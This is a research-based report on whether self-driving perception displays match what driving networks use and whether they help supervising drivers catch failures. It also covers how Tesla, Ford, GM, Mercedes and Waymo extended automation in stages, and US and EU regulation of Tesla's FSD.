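Tesla argues that the extra outputs and the driving are based on the same understanding of the scene. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy compares the outputs to reasoning traces that help produce the correct action. If a car parks too close to its neighbour, engineers can use the three-dimensional reconstruction to check whether the network misjudged the gap. According to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), a translation of a post by Elluswamy, a small version of a model that reasons in language already runs in version 14 of Full Self-Driving.

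Research on other networks offers some support for this. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) compares five sources of visual features in a research planner called TransFuser. The features that gave better maps of the scene also tended to give better driving plans. However, this finding is about average quality, and a network that maps and plans well on average could still do one of them badly at a particular junction.

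Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, tested how individual road users affected the path planned by SparseDrive, a public end-to-end planner. For 81 moments of recorded driving, they removed each detected road user in turn from the information the planner could use and measured how far the planned path moved. They also judged from position, speed and type whether that road user could physically affect the car. Removing relevant road users moved the path 9.5 times as much, on average, as removing irrelevant ones. A driver who saw SparseDrive's detections on a screen would usually be right to assume that the car ahead mattered to the planned path and that a car parked well off to the side did not.

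SparseDrive is a favourable case because its planner takes the list of detected road users directly as input. An engineer could run the same test on Tesla's system by deleting a pedestrian highlighted on the screen from what the network perceives and checking whether the planned path changes. Tesla would have to run that test itself or give others access to the network.

In almost 16,000 trials, *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the sensor input of Alpamayo R1, a driving model that outputs a short written explanation along with its path. The path moved by an average of 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed. A change in the explanation is therefore a useful sign that the model's driving has changed too.

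### The case that they can diverge

Some designs don't use the scene outputs to decide how to drive. In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues train perception, prediction and planning side by side on shared features, with no module depending on another's output. An operator can speed up the system by switching modules off while the car is driving. If the planner works just as well with the perception module off, it can't have been using that module's picture of the scene as an input.

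Developers may also have little reason to keep such outputs accurate. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) builds on PARA-Drive but drops several extra tasks because in early tests they slowed the system without clearly improving its driving. *MAP* (2025), a paper on using road maps inside these networks, criticizes developers for rarely checking whether the intermediate maps are correct and often using them only as a training aid.

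A network can also learn to associate an action with the wrong cause. If drivers in the training data often slowed for hazards near a particular kind of roadside object, the network may learn to brake for the object instead of the hazard. Elluswamy gives a similar example of a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking, and calls learning the correct causes an incredibly challenging problem.

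Guo and colleagues found some evidence of this in SparseDrive. In each frame they identified the irrelevant road user that most influenced the planned path. On average, these road users moved the path as much as a typical relevant one did. Comparing the largest of dozens of values with an average makes the problem look more common than it is. Still, in some frames the planner was responding to something that could not affect the car, and a screen showing every detected object would not have revealed which object it was.

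The most direct way to test whether a model's account of the scene controls its driving is to change the account and leave the images alone. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four driving models this way, all of which write out their reasoning before they choose a path. For example, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian on a crossing with one stating that the way ahead was clear. They then measured how much more this changed the path than a harmless rewording did. The effect was small compared with blanking out the cameras, so the written reasons had little control over the driving.

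Alpamayo R1 was one of the four models, but this result need not contradict *Lost in Fog* if the explanation and the path both depend on the images and the path depends only weakly on the explanation. Fog would then degrade both, while editing the explanation would barely change the path. If a rendered scene behaves the same way, a driver could treat a flickering or distorted picture as a warning that the driving may also be going wrong. But the driver could not infer from a correct picture of a cyclist that the car would give way.

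Training a model to plan from its own reasoning does not necessarily fix this. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes a model that learned to write out its reasoning and then to plan from it. The model planned well until the researchers removed background information they had been supplying as text. Its planning then got drastically worse, because it had relied on that text more than on its reasoning.

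All of these experiments used research models rather than production cars, and several tested written explanations rather than pictures. They show that a network can describe a scene correctly even when its steering depends on other factors, but not how often that happens in a Tesla.

One remedy is to require the car's planned path to agree with the displayed facts. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to output facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. They detected no benefit from feeding these facts to two learned components of a driving system. They then added a fixed rule that rejects any planned path that contradicts one of the facts, such as a path that crosses the stop line at a red light. A person can look up the cause of each rejection, and a screen could display it.

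The rule depends on accurate facts, and the model that supplied them missed about a third of the red lights in real camera images. On a set of difficult scenes, the rule raised the driving score by 2.4 points, but much of that gain could be chance. When the researchers supplied exact facts from maps and annotations instead, the rule clearly beat a control that altered the same paths without using any facts. They also tested a simpler rule, which only limited how far the car could travel, on a stronger version of the planner. It made almost no difference on the difficult scenes and lowered the score on ordinary ones from 90.2 to 88.2.

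## Do perception displays help drivers catch the system's mistakes?

Even an accurate perception display improves supervision only if drivers use it to catch errors, such as a pedestrian on the road who is missing from the screen. But the screen is usually right, and after watching it show hundreds of cars correctly, a driver may trust the system more and watch the road less.

The two effects predict different results when the system fails:

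| Measure | If the display reveals mistakes | If the display mainly reassures |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in silent failures | More of them, and earlier | No more than without it, or fewer |
| Trust | Falls when the picture is wrong | Rises whether the picture is right or wrong |
| Attention | Driver compares the picture with the road | Driver looks at the road less |

Takeovers are the most important measure because they prevent crashes. Trust is harder to interpret. If drivers underestimate a system, a display that raises their trust makes that trust more accurate, but a display that raises trust no matter how badly the system is working is dangerous.

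### Six silent failures each

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, staged silent failures for 48 drivers in a moving-base simulator in Guangzhou. The drivers were 23 to 42 years old, had driven at least 5,000 km in the past year, and owned or knew a car with driving automation. Each drove with one of four versions of a simulated windscreen display:

- no added information;
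- coloured, labelled boxes around the objects that the system had detected;
- a green line showing the planned path for the next three to five seconds, with shading for the stopping margin;
- the boxes and the path together.

Twelve drivers used each version, six by day and six by night. Each driver met six failures on a city route. Three involved a hazard in plain view, such as a parked car pulling out or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, an object hid the hazard at first, as when a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board. The hazard or the object hiding it was visible for at least eight seconds.

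During a failure, the display left out the box around the hazard, drew a path into the hazard, or did both, depending on the version. The system issued no takeover request. Drivers with a display therefore always had evidence of the failure. Drivers of production cars might not, because the display may not match what the planner is using.

The researchers counted a takeover when a driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way down. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the scene, so the experiment measured whether drivers reacted, but not whether they would have avoided the crash.

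Boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display (average 5.2, maximum 7), but did not significantly raise trust. Showing the planned path raised trust by 15.5 points, against an average of 45.7, without significantly raising awareness in the same analysis. Drivers who saw both reported the most trust, but less awareness than drivers who saw only the boxes.

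The increase in trust is surprising, because drivers gave their ratings after each failure, when the path line had just run into a pedestrian or a parked car. A trust score does not distinguish between trusting the car to show what it is about to do and trusting it to avoid a collision, and the drivers may have meant the first.

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events that the paper tabulates. The design should have produced 288 events, and the paper does not explain why 70 are missing. The type of display had no statistically significant direct effect on whether drivers took over (p = 0.2).

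Lighting and visibility had much clearer effects. When drivers took over, they had 0.59 seconds less time left at night than by day, and 1.06 seconds less when the hazard had been hidden than when it was in plain view. On average, they had only 1.1 seconds left. At 50 km/h, a car covers 15 metres in that time and needs 14 metres to stop with firm braking on a dry road.

### The case for an indirect benefit

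Wang and colleagues argue that the displays made a takeover more likely by improving awareness. They tested this with a path analysis, which separates the effect that passes through awareness (the indirect effect) from any other effect the display has on takeovers (the direct effect). In this model, boxes raised awareness by 0.84 units and each unit of awareness raised the takeover score by 0.51, so the indirect effect of the boxes was 0.84 × 0.51, or 0.43.

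| Display | Effect on awareness | Indirect effect on takeovers | Direct effect on takeovers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.64 | 0.33 | −0.34 | About 0 |
| Boxes and path | 0.41 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

All three indirect effects are statistically significant and none of the direct effects is, but the estimates of the direct effects are very imprecise. For the planned path, the 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from −1.00 to 0.31, which allows for serious harm as well as some benefit. The best estimate of this effect almost exactly cancels the path's indirect benefit. The published tables do not give the takeover rate for each display, which would be the simplest check on whether the displays worked.

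The link from awareness to takeovers has a further weakness. The researchers assigned the displays at random, so the displays probably did cause the differences in reported awareness, but awareness itself could not be randomly assigned. Drivers also rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the failure. Someone who has just braked in time may well conclude that they had been alert, in which case the takeover raised the rating.

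Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can bias such ratings. Their brain recordings offer some independent support, since drivers who reported more awareness also had weaker alpha waves over the parietal region, a recognised sign of visual attention. But the relationship was weak, and the statistical model explained only about 5% of the variation in that signal. A better test would be to pause the drive before the hazard appears and ask the driver what is around the car.

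The sample was also small, so the non-significant result is only weak evidence that display type has no effect. The researchers calculated that the study had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. If 85% of drivers catch a failure without a display and 95% catch it with one, an experiment with one failure per driver would need about 140 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. This experiment had 12 drivers per display, though each faced six failures.

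The drivers were also unusually well prepared. Each had practised with the assigned display on a drive that included a silent failure, then encountered six more silent failures in one session, so they knew that the system would miss things and what a miss looked like. An owner whose car has made no visible error for months has much less reason to check for a missing box. The experiment therefore probably overstates how often ordinary drivers would notice a missing box.

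The paper's results table shows that drivers reported slightly less awareness at night, and they also took over less often. This conflicts with the paper's discussion, which describes a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers were more aware after dark.

### Other simulator evidence

*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler, 2021) compared a windscreen overlay with a baseline display during partially automated city driving in which the system malfunctioned without a takeover request. Drivers with the overlay spent a smaller share of the time looking at the instrument panel and trusted the system more. The researchers concluded that the overlay had more potential to prevent crashes.

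These results suggest that a display can both raise trust and help drivers catch errors, so a rise in trust alone does not show that a display is harmful. Many drivers still crashed whichever display they had, and Feierle and colleagues took this as a sign that partial automation in cities needs some other fallback.

Planned-path displays also have more support than the Guangzhou results suggest. *Walking the Line*, an abstract from the psychologist Kyung Hun Jung's research group, suggests that drivers who see the planned route on the windscreen may notice a coming crash in time even without a takeover request. According to Wang and colleagues, projecting the path improved drivers' responses to silent failures in an experiment that Jung and two co-authors published in 2023.

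It is therefore too early to say whether boxes or a path line would help drivers more. Drivers in the Guangzhou experiment reported better awareness with boxes, but Jung's work suggests that a path line helps with takeovers, which matter more than reported awareness.

### What videos show about trust

In most research on perception displays, participants watch a video of a drive and then rate their trust, awareness and mental effort in a questionnaire. They have no controls and never have to take over from a failing system, so these studies can show how a display changes people's opinion of a car but not whether it helps them catch a mistake. Most of the studies also ask participants to imagine a highly automated car, in which they would be passengers rather than supervisors.

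Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues, in *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (2017), seated 30 people in a parked Volkswagen and projected films of city driving onto the garage wall ahead. Each person tried three displays: a miniature world based on Tesla's display, a cartoon chauffeur who looked at hazards, and plain turn indicators. On a scale from 0 to 4, average trust was 2.9 with the miniature world, 2.7 with the chauffeur and 2.4 with the indicators. These differences were not statistically significant, but trust did differ significantly when participants compared all three displays side by side at the end.

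This is modest evidence that showing the car's understanding of a scene makes people trust it more. We can't tell from it whether the extra trust is justified, because the designers animated the miniature world to match the films rather than generating it with a perception system, so it could not reveal such a system's mistakes.

Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, tested flawless and flawed versions of a display in separate studies. The display coloured in each road user and sign that the system had recognised. In a computer-generated city, where the colouring was perfect, 32 people rated their trust in the car at 5.17 on average with the full windscreen version and 4.29 with no display. The difference was just short of statistical significance.

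Another 41 people then watched a real drive through Ulm, Germany, with a display that used a neural network to colour the objects, or without it. The network made mistakes and the colours flickered. Trust was now almost identical with the display (3.32) and without it (3.31). One participant wrote that "the visualization made me realize, how bad the recognition still works", and described their earlier trust as excessive.

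The display revealed the system's mistakes to that participant. On average, though, participants rated the car's ability to recognise objects higher with the flawed colouring than without it. They also rated their own awareness higher (21.0 compared with 16.6), but nobody tested whether they had noticed more of what was in the street.

In a larger study, *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) divided 216 people among eight versions of a real driving video. The versions covered every combination of detected objects, predictions of what other road users would do, and the car's planned path, from none of the three to all of them.

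In the video study, the planned path lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 on a five-point scale, whereas in Guangzhou it raised trust. One possible reason is that the Guangzhou drivers had to supervise the car and could use the path to decide when to step in, while the video's viewers could only watch. Another is that the video showed the path as a row of arrows whose colour indicated how certain the plan was, which may have drawn viewers' attention to the system's uncertainty. Neither study tested these explanations.

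Predictions did worst, as viewers who saw them reported more mental effort and clutter and rated the car as worse at recognising pedestrians. Viewers' overall situation awareness did not differ between the display versions. Those who saw no predictions gave the car 5.65 out of 7 for recognising every pedestrian perfectly, although no current system can do that. Colley and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that people trust automated cars too much to begin with. If so, a display that lowers trust may be useful.

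In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) showed fifty people a morning and an evening commute on each of three days, with detected objects coloured in and icons showing whether pedestrians were likely to cross. Real neural networks produced the colouring and the icons, and the researchers left the networks' errors in. Average trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, while self-reported awareness did not change.

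That is roughly what one would expect if the display mainly reassured people, since viewers trusted the car more on the third day than on the first, although its networks had not improved. However, everyone in the study saw the display, so people might have become just as trusting after watching six uneventful drives without one. Three days is also too short to reveal the habits that owners form over months.

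### Does reported trust change what drivers do?

A higher questionnaire score matters for safety only if it changes behaviour. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, asked 16 people to drive a simulated Level 3 car through a city with roadworks. The drivers could switch the automation on or off. The simulator paused at junctions, and they rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload.

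The researchers fitted a separate model to each driver. In the model, the driver uses the automation if trust or workload is above a personal threshold, or if perceived risk is below a personal threshold. Trust, perceived risk or both accounted for the switching in most participants, while workload accounted for it in only one participant.

If this is right, a display that raises a driver's trust above the threshold could lead them to leave the automation on through roadworks where they would otherwise have steered. That would be a mistake only if the system could not handle the roadworks. In this simulator it always could, so the study, which did not test any displays, shows that trust affects use but not that it causes overreliance.

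Drivers can also leave the automation on and still watch closely. Haeuslschmid and colleagues cite gaze research by Hergeth and colleagues, which found that drivers who reported more trust checked on the automation less often. This is the strongest reason to worry about displays that raise trust, but it is a correlation across drivers, and a display might raise trust while also giving drivers a quicker way to check.

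### Showing the system's uncertainty

A display that shows how confident the system is might avoid false reassurance. Researchers have tried this in several forms, and the effects on trust disagree:

- Beller and colleagues (2013) showed a simple face-like symbol when the system reached its limits. Drivers took over with more time left before a collision, and both their awareness and their trust were higher.
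- Helldin and colleagues (2013) used bars to show how well the system could cope. Drivers took over faster but trusted the system less.
- Peintner and colleagues (2022) found that bars or percentages lowered trust and lengthened the time people spent interacting with the system, as Jansen and colleagues report.

Drivers responded better with the displays in both 2013 studies, but trust rose in one study and fell in the other. Trust scores are therefore a poor substitute for measuring takeovers. A designer who chose the more trusted display would have rejected Helldin's bars, even though drivers took over faster with them.

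The form of the display may explain some of the disagreement. Colley and colleagues point out that a bar or a symbol does not show what is causing the system's uncertainty. A driver who sees the bar drop has to search the whole scene for the problem. Colouring individual objects narrows the search, because the driver can see which cyclist keeps disappearing from the display.

Uncertainty displays can show only the uncertainty that the software has calculated, so they miss the most dangerous silent failures, in which the software assigns high confidence to a wrong classification. In the earlier example of the child trailer at dusk, an uncertainty display could have shown the low-scoring trailer as a faint outline. But if the network had classified the trailer as a shadow with high confidence, there would have been no uncertainty to show.

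### The costs of looking

A display also takes attention away from the road. In the computer-generated city, Colley and colleagues tested the same information on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard and on the windscreen. People rated the tablet as more mentally demanding and less usable than the windscreen, and some called it too distracting.

Adding road signs to the display made the windscreen version more usable but the tablet version slightly less so. The researchers suggest this was because tablet viewers had to match every extra item to its counterpart in the street. If so, the fuller scenes on Tesla's and XPeng's screens may be harder to check than simpler ones, even though they show more of what a supervisor needs to know.

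The main drawback of windscreen displays is clutter. Ratings of clutter in the 216-person study rose from 2.53 to 4.16 out of 7 when the researchers added predictions. In Guangzhou, drivers reported less awareness with boxes and path combined than with boxes alone, even though the combination should have made mistakes easiest to spot. It can show both that a person has no box and that the path runs through them. Wang and colleagues think the extra graphics may have overloaded the drivers.

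When a network keeps losing and regaining an object, the object's outline flickers on the display. Colley and colleagues left the flicker in because it accurately shows that the system is having trouble. Participants found it disturbing, and one asked for as little as possible. For the three-day study, Jansen and colleagues filtered out some overlapping detections to reduce flicker. Smoothing makes a display more pleasant, but it can also remove one of the few visible signs of poor detection.

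The hardest problem is that the display doesn't show objects the system has failed to detect. Suppose ten people are standing near a crossing and the system has missed one. The display puts boxes around the other nine, which draws the driver's attention to people the system has already detected. To find the tenth, the driver has to look at the people themselves and notice that one has no box. A driver who does that is already watching the road carefully and might have spotted the danger without the display.

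A path line avoids part of this problem because the driver can see the conflict as a line running through a person. But the line also runs towards every queue of stopped cars, when the car is usually about to brake. The driver can tell a mistake from normal driving only if the display also shows where the car is set to slow down. The Guangzhou display used shading for this, and Tesla has used a line that fades where the car will stop.

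Neither display helps much before a hazard appears. If an advertising board hides a pedestrian, the system has nothing to detect, so a missing box is not yet an error. The driver has to anticipate that someone might step out.

### Tests on the road

None of these experiments took place on a public road or used the display of a car on sale. The closest to a production display was the miniature world that Haeuslschmid and colleagues based on Tesla's display, which they tested with participants sitting in a garage. No published experiment appears to measure whether a production display helps drivers catch silent failures in traffic.

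Such an experiment is difficult because researchers cannot safely let a car steer at a real cyclist. They could stage a failure on a test track with a soft dummy, in a car with a second set of controls. To avoid the main weaknesses of the Guangzhou study, they would give drivers no practice failure, stage the failure late in a long drive, and record where each driver was looking. They would also need a group with no display.

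Carmakers could study the effect of these displays in ordinary driving, without staging any failures. Tesla already lets owners change the size of the driving view and asks them why they took over. It could assign the default size at random across thousands of cars and compare how often and how early drivers stepped in before a hazard. Cabin cameras could show whether the larger view drew drivers' eyes from the road. Random assignment matters because careful drivers may prefer one size, which would make it misleading to compare owners who chose a large view with those who chose a small one.

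## How has automation been extended in stages?

Carmakers have mostly extended automation step by step, an approach known as staged autonomy. Many of these steps do not change a car's SAE level. Tesla's software went from keeping a motorway lane in 2015 to driving across a city in 2020 but remained at Level 2, even though each step changed what the driver had to watch for.

### Six ways to extend automation

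A carmaker can extend automation by adding functions, such as changing lanes or stopping at traffic lights. It can allow the system on more types of road, or let drivers take their hands off the wheel and later their eyes off the road. It can offer the system to more people. It can also change who supervises the car: the owner, an employee in the car, staff in a remote office, or nobody.

Carmakers have taken these steps in different orders. Ford allowed hands-free driving early, but only on certain highways. Tesla allowed its system on city streets early, but for years still asked drivers to touch the wheel.

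| System | Where it drives | Hands and eyes | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise, hands-free mode | Mapped highways | Hands off, eyes on | Owner |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised), US | Most roads | No routine hands-on reminder while the cabin camera can see the driver's eyes | Owner |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, as sold in Germany in 2025 | Motorways, up to 95 km/h | Hands and eyes off | Nobody, but the driver must answer a takeover request |
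| Tesla robotaxis, San Francisco Bay Area | Service area | Passengers do not drive | Employee in the car |
| Tesla robotaxis, Austin | Small service area | Passengers do not drive | Nobody in the car |
| Waymo robotaxis | Service areas in several US cities | Passengers do not drive | Nobody in the car; remote staff can advise it |

### Tesla opened most roads first

Tesla began fitting cars with Autopilot sensors in 2014 and switched on automatic steering a year later. In 2018 it added Navigate on Autopilot, which suggested lane changes on highways and took exits. At first the driver had to confirm each lane change, but from 2019 drivers could turn the confirmation off. Tesla introduced automatic responses to traffic lights in a similar way in 2020. The first version slowed for every light, even a green one, unless the driver confirmed that it was safe to continue, and later versions dropped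 some of those confirmations.

Having to confirm a manoeuvre forces the driver to look at the situation before the car acts. When Tesla removed this requirement, the car's functions stayed the same, but the driver's job changed from approving manoeuvres to catching bad ones.

City driving arrived in October 2020 with Full Self-Driving Beta, which Tesla gave to a small group of employees and owners. In September 2021 it let other buyers of the package request the software and ranked them by a Safety Score. Tesla published the formula, which first predicts collisions per million miles (coefficients rounded here):

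Predicted collisions = 0.683 × 1.0145^F × 1.127^B × 1.020^T × 1.001^C × 1.317^A

Safety Score = 115.4 − 22.5 × predicted collisions

F is the number of forward collision warnings per 1,000 miles. B, T and C are percentages that measure hard braking, aggressive turning and following too closely. A is 1 if Autopilot has locked the driver out for ignoring its warnings, and 0 otherwise. A driver with zero on every measure scores 100. One lockout raises the predicted collisions by 32% and lowers that driver's score to about 95. Hard braking at 2% lowers the score by almost as much.

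Tesla first released its Full Self-Driving beta to owners with a Safety Score of 100, then lowered the threshold in steps. In November 2022 it opened the software to everyone in North America who had bought the package.

The score mostly measured how people drove by hand, and only the lockout term related directly to supervision. A driver who brakes gently may still be poor at monitoring an automated system for an hour. The selection also made the early testers an unusually careful group, so their record was weak evidence of what would happen when everyone else had the software.

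By the third quarter of 2026, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) had 1.74 million active subscriptions, 67% more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's results. More than three-quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America came with a subscription.

### Tesla's robotaxis and the empty driver's seat

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with invited passengers and an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it began offering some rides with no employee on board. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that by August the entire Austin fleet appeared to be running without employees on board. On 3 September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals.

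Tesla's unsupervised service is still small. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that it covers mostly small parts of six US metropolitan areas, and that the cars keep to low-speed routes and largely avoid highways. In the Bay Area every car still has a safety driver. In October, Tesla put its total at nearly 2 million unsupervised miles. Waymo was about 200 million miles ahead in September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. In Houston, Tesla had 34 cars for an enlarged zone (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*).

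As of December 2026, no Tesla owner can use unsupervised driving in a private car. On the October earnings call, Ashok Elluswamy gave the second quarter of 2027 as the target. Lambert reports that owners will first add their cars to the fleet Tesla manages, so the cars would drive themselves only where the robotaxis already run. Tesla may also deliver Cybercabs to customers before the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that the buyers would not be able to use them.

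Tesla has long presented unsupervised driving as a future software update for owners' cars. To remove the supervisor from its robotaxis, however, Tesla excluded most of the roads where customers use the supervised version and operated the cars itself.

### Ford and General Motors started on mapped highways

General Motors introduced Super Cruise on a Cadillac in 2017. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel from the start, but only on highways that the company had mapped in detail, and a camera checked where they were looking. GM then added roads to the map and extended the system to lane changes and towing.

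Ford extended BlueCruise in the same order. According to Dnistran's *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, the first version, in 2021, kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance on a limited number of US highways. Version 1.2, in 2022, added hands-free lane changes and let the car shift within its lane in response to its surroundings. Version 1.4, from 2024, stays engaged eight times longer than the first. The latest addition is hands-free driving with a trailer, for the 2027 F-150 pickup. Drivers passed a billion hands-free miles in autumn 2026.

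Highways suit this approach because they have no crossing traffic and few pedestrians, so the driver has fewer kinds of error to watch for. But speeds are higher, so the driver has little time to react if the system misses an obstacle.

GM and Ford both plan to introduce eyes-off highway driving in 2028. GM will offer it first on the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ, and Ford intends to offer it on its new low-cost electric vehicles. This will be a bigger change than any Ford has made to BlueCruise so far. Ford can currently let its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at highway speeds because the driver is supposed to be watching the road. In an eyes-off car, the driver doesn't have to watch, so the car must either respond to a stopped vehicle itself or detect the problem early enough to issue a takeover request.

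Ford once planned to skip these stages. In 2016 it promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals for commercial service by 2021. It gave up on its driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022, saying that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off, and moved the money to Level 2 and Level 3 systems.

### Mercedes and BMW tried Level 3

Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, under a UN regulation that then limited such systems to 60 km/h. With the system on, the driver could legally watch a film in a motorway traffic jam. Mercedes later offered a more limited version in Nevada and California, and in 2025 it raised the top speed in Germany to 95 km/h, provided the car was in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series in 2024. The system worked at up to 60 km/h, including in the dark.

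In January 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, out of the updated S-Class and focused instead on a Level 2 system for city streets. Soon afterwards, the German press reported that BMW would also drop its Level 3 option from the updated 7 Series.

The economics of Level 3 were difficult because the system frees the driver's time only while its operating conditions last. A commuter who meets one suitable traffic jam a week gets little for several thousand euros. A Level 2 system can stay on for most of the trip because the driver corrects its errors. Buyers may well prefer Level 2, even though they can never look away from the road, and the maker avoids responsibility for the driving.

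### Waymo turned away from supervision

In 2012, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, was working towards a supervised highway product. According to the project's own monthly report for October 2015, employees from outside the team volunteered to use the cars on the freeway part of their commute. They drove to the freeway and merged by hand, then switched the system on in a single lane. The team told them to pay attention all the time, and they signed a promise to do so. They knew a camera was recording them.

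The volunteers found their commutes less tiring, but they stopped paying attention. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone with. Google concluded that people trust the technology very quickly once they see it work, and then struggle to switch in and out of driving. It considered features to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that need no driver.

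This was a company's description of an informal trial, with no published numbers and no comparison group. The trial also predates modern driver monitoring systems, so it can't show whether a camera that issued warnings would have kept the volunteers' eyes on the road. It does show that instructions, a signed promise and a recording camera were not enough for some employees.

Waymo has still moved in stages, but its stages changed whether employees supervised the cars, who could ride and where the cars drove. Employees supervised the cars at first, and Waymo has never asked customers to do so. It took the employees out of some cars in a Phoenix suburb in 2017, opened driverless rides there to the public in 2020, and then added cities and, in late 2025, freeway trips for passengers. Remote staff can respond when a car requests help with a confusing scene, but the car's software keeps control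 of the driving.

### American regulators mostly act after release

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla could release its city-driving feature without approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator. The agency can investigate after release and seek a recall. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because it had programmed the beta so that it could roll slowly through stop signs, which it fixed with a software update.

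In 2026 NHTSA moved an investigation into how Tesla's self-driving feature copes with fog and other poor visibility to a stage that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million Teslas, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). NHTSA has also sent Tesla 21 requests about how the company certified the Cybercab, 苏 reports.

States add their own conditions. California requires companies to report data on systems above Level 2, and according to Lambert, Tesla keeps safety drivers in its Bay Area cars because it is reluctant to release that data.

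### Europe's exemptions for Tesla

In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval before it sells a system. UN Regulation 171 sets the terms for Level 2. The Finnish transport agency Traficom notes that authorities can already approve systems that make steering manoeuvres while the driver holds the wheel, and hands-off systems for motorways. Tesla wanted hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres on all roads.

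It applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets a member state approve new technology that existing rules do not fit. Tesla asked for five exemptions:

- to start manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation, and withhold requests to hold the wheel, on highways while the car can monitor the driver visually;
- to do the same on other roads;
- to start manoeuvres even when the car has judged the driver inattentive or is issuing warnings;
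- to corner harder than the regulation allows;
- to exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match surrounding traffic.

The third request goes furthest, because it removes a safeguard when the driver is least able to catch a mistake. In support, Tesla cited 513 million lane changes in North America. A driver monitoring warning came in the seven seconds before 2.5% of them, and a request to look at the road before 0.6%. Tesla takes this as proof of high attentiveness, but 2.5% is almost 13 million lane changes. Because a monitor warns only after a delay, some drivers who received no warning may also have been looking away.

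Tesla also reported that over 90% of drivers in its European test cars made at least one relevant check before the car crossed the lane line. Those drivers worked for Tesla's engineering fleet. Looking at the screen counted as a check, although UN R171 treats that as looking away from the road.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that the testing included 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, more than 13,000 ride-alongs with customers and over 4,500 track scenarios. RDW stressed that a car with the system is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* justifies the approval by the car's "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver", which it says makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance.

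The approval was valid only in the Netherlands, but other member states could recognise it. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had done so by 12 June, according to *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026), a letter from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) to transport ministers. Denmark recognised it even though, according to evmagz, citing Reuters, Danish officials had been among the Nordic regulators with doubts about the system's name, its speed and its behaviour on icy roads. By late November, nearly a dozen countries had followed the Netherlands, the largest of them Italy.

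Speed became the main bargaining point. The Dutch version could drive up to 50% above the detected limit, as Lambert reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026). That would allow 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Germany agreed with Tesla on a margin of 10%, or 55 km/h in the same zone, and on a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. In return, Germany's transport minister backed approval across the EU. Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's population, so its support matters a lot in the vote.

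That vote has not yet taken place. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The committee did not vote at two earlier meetings, and the next is on 15 December. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission wants safety-related changes to the system before granting approval. If the Commission refuses, the Dutch authority must by law withdraw its provisional approval six months later.

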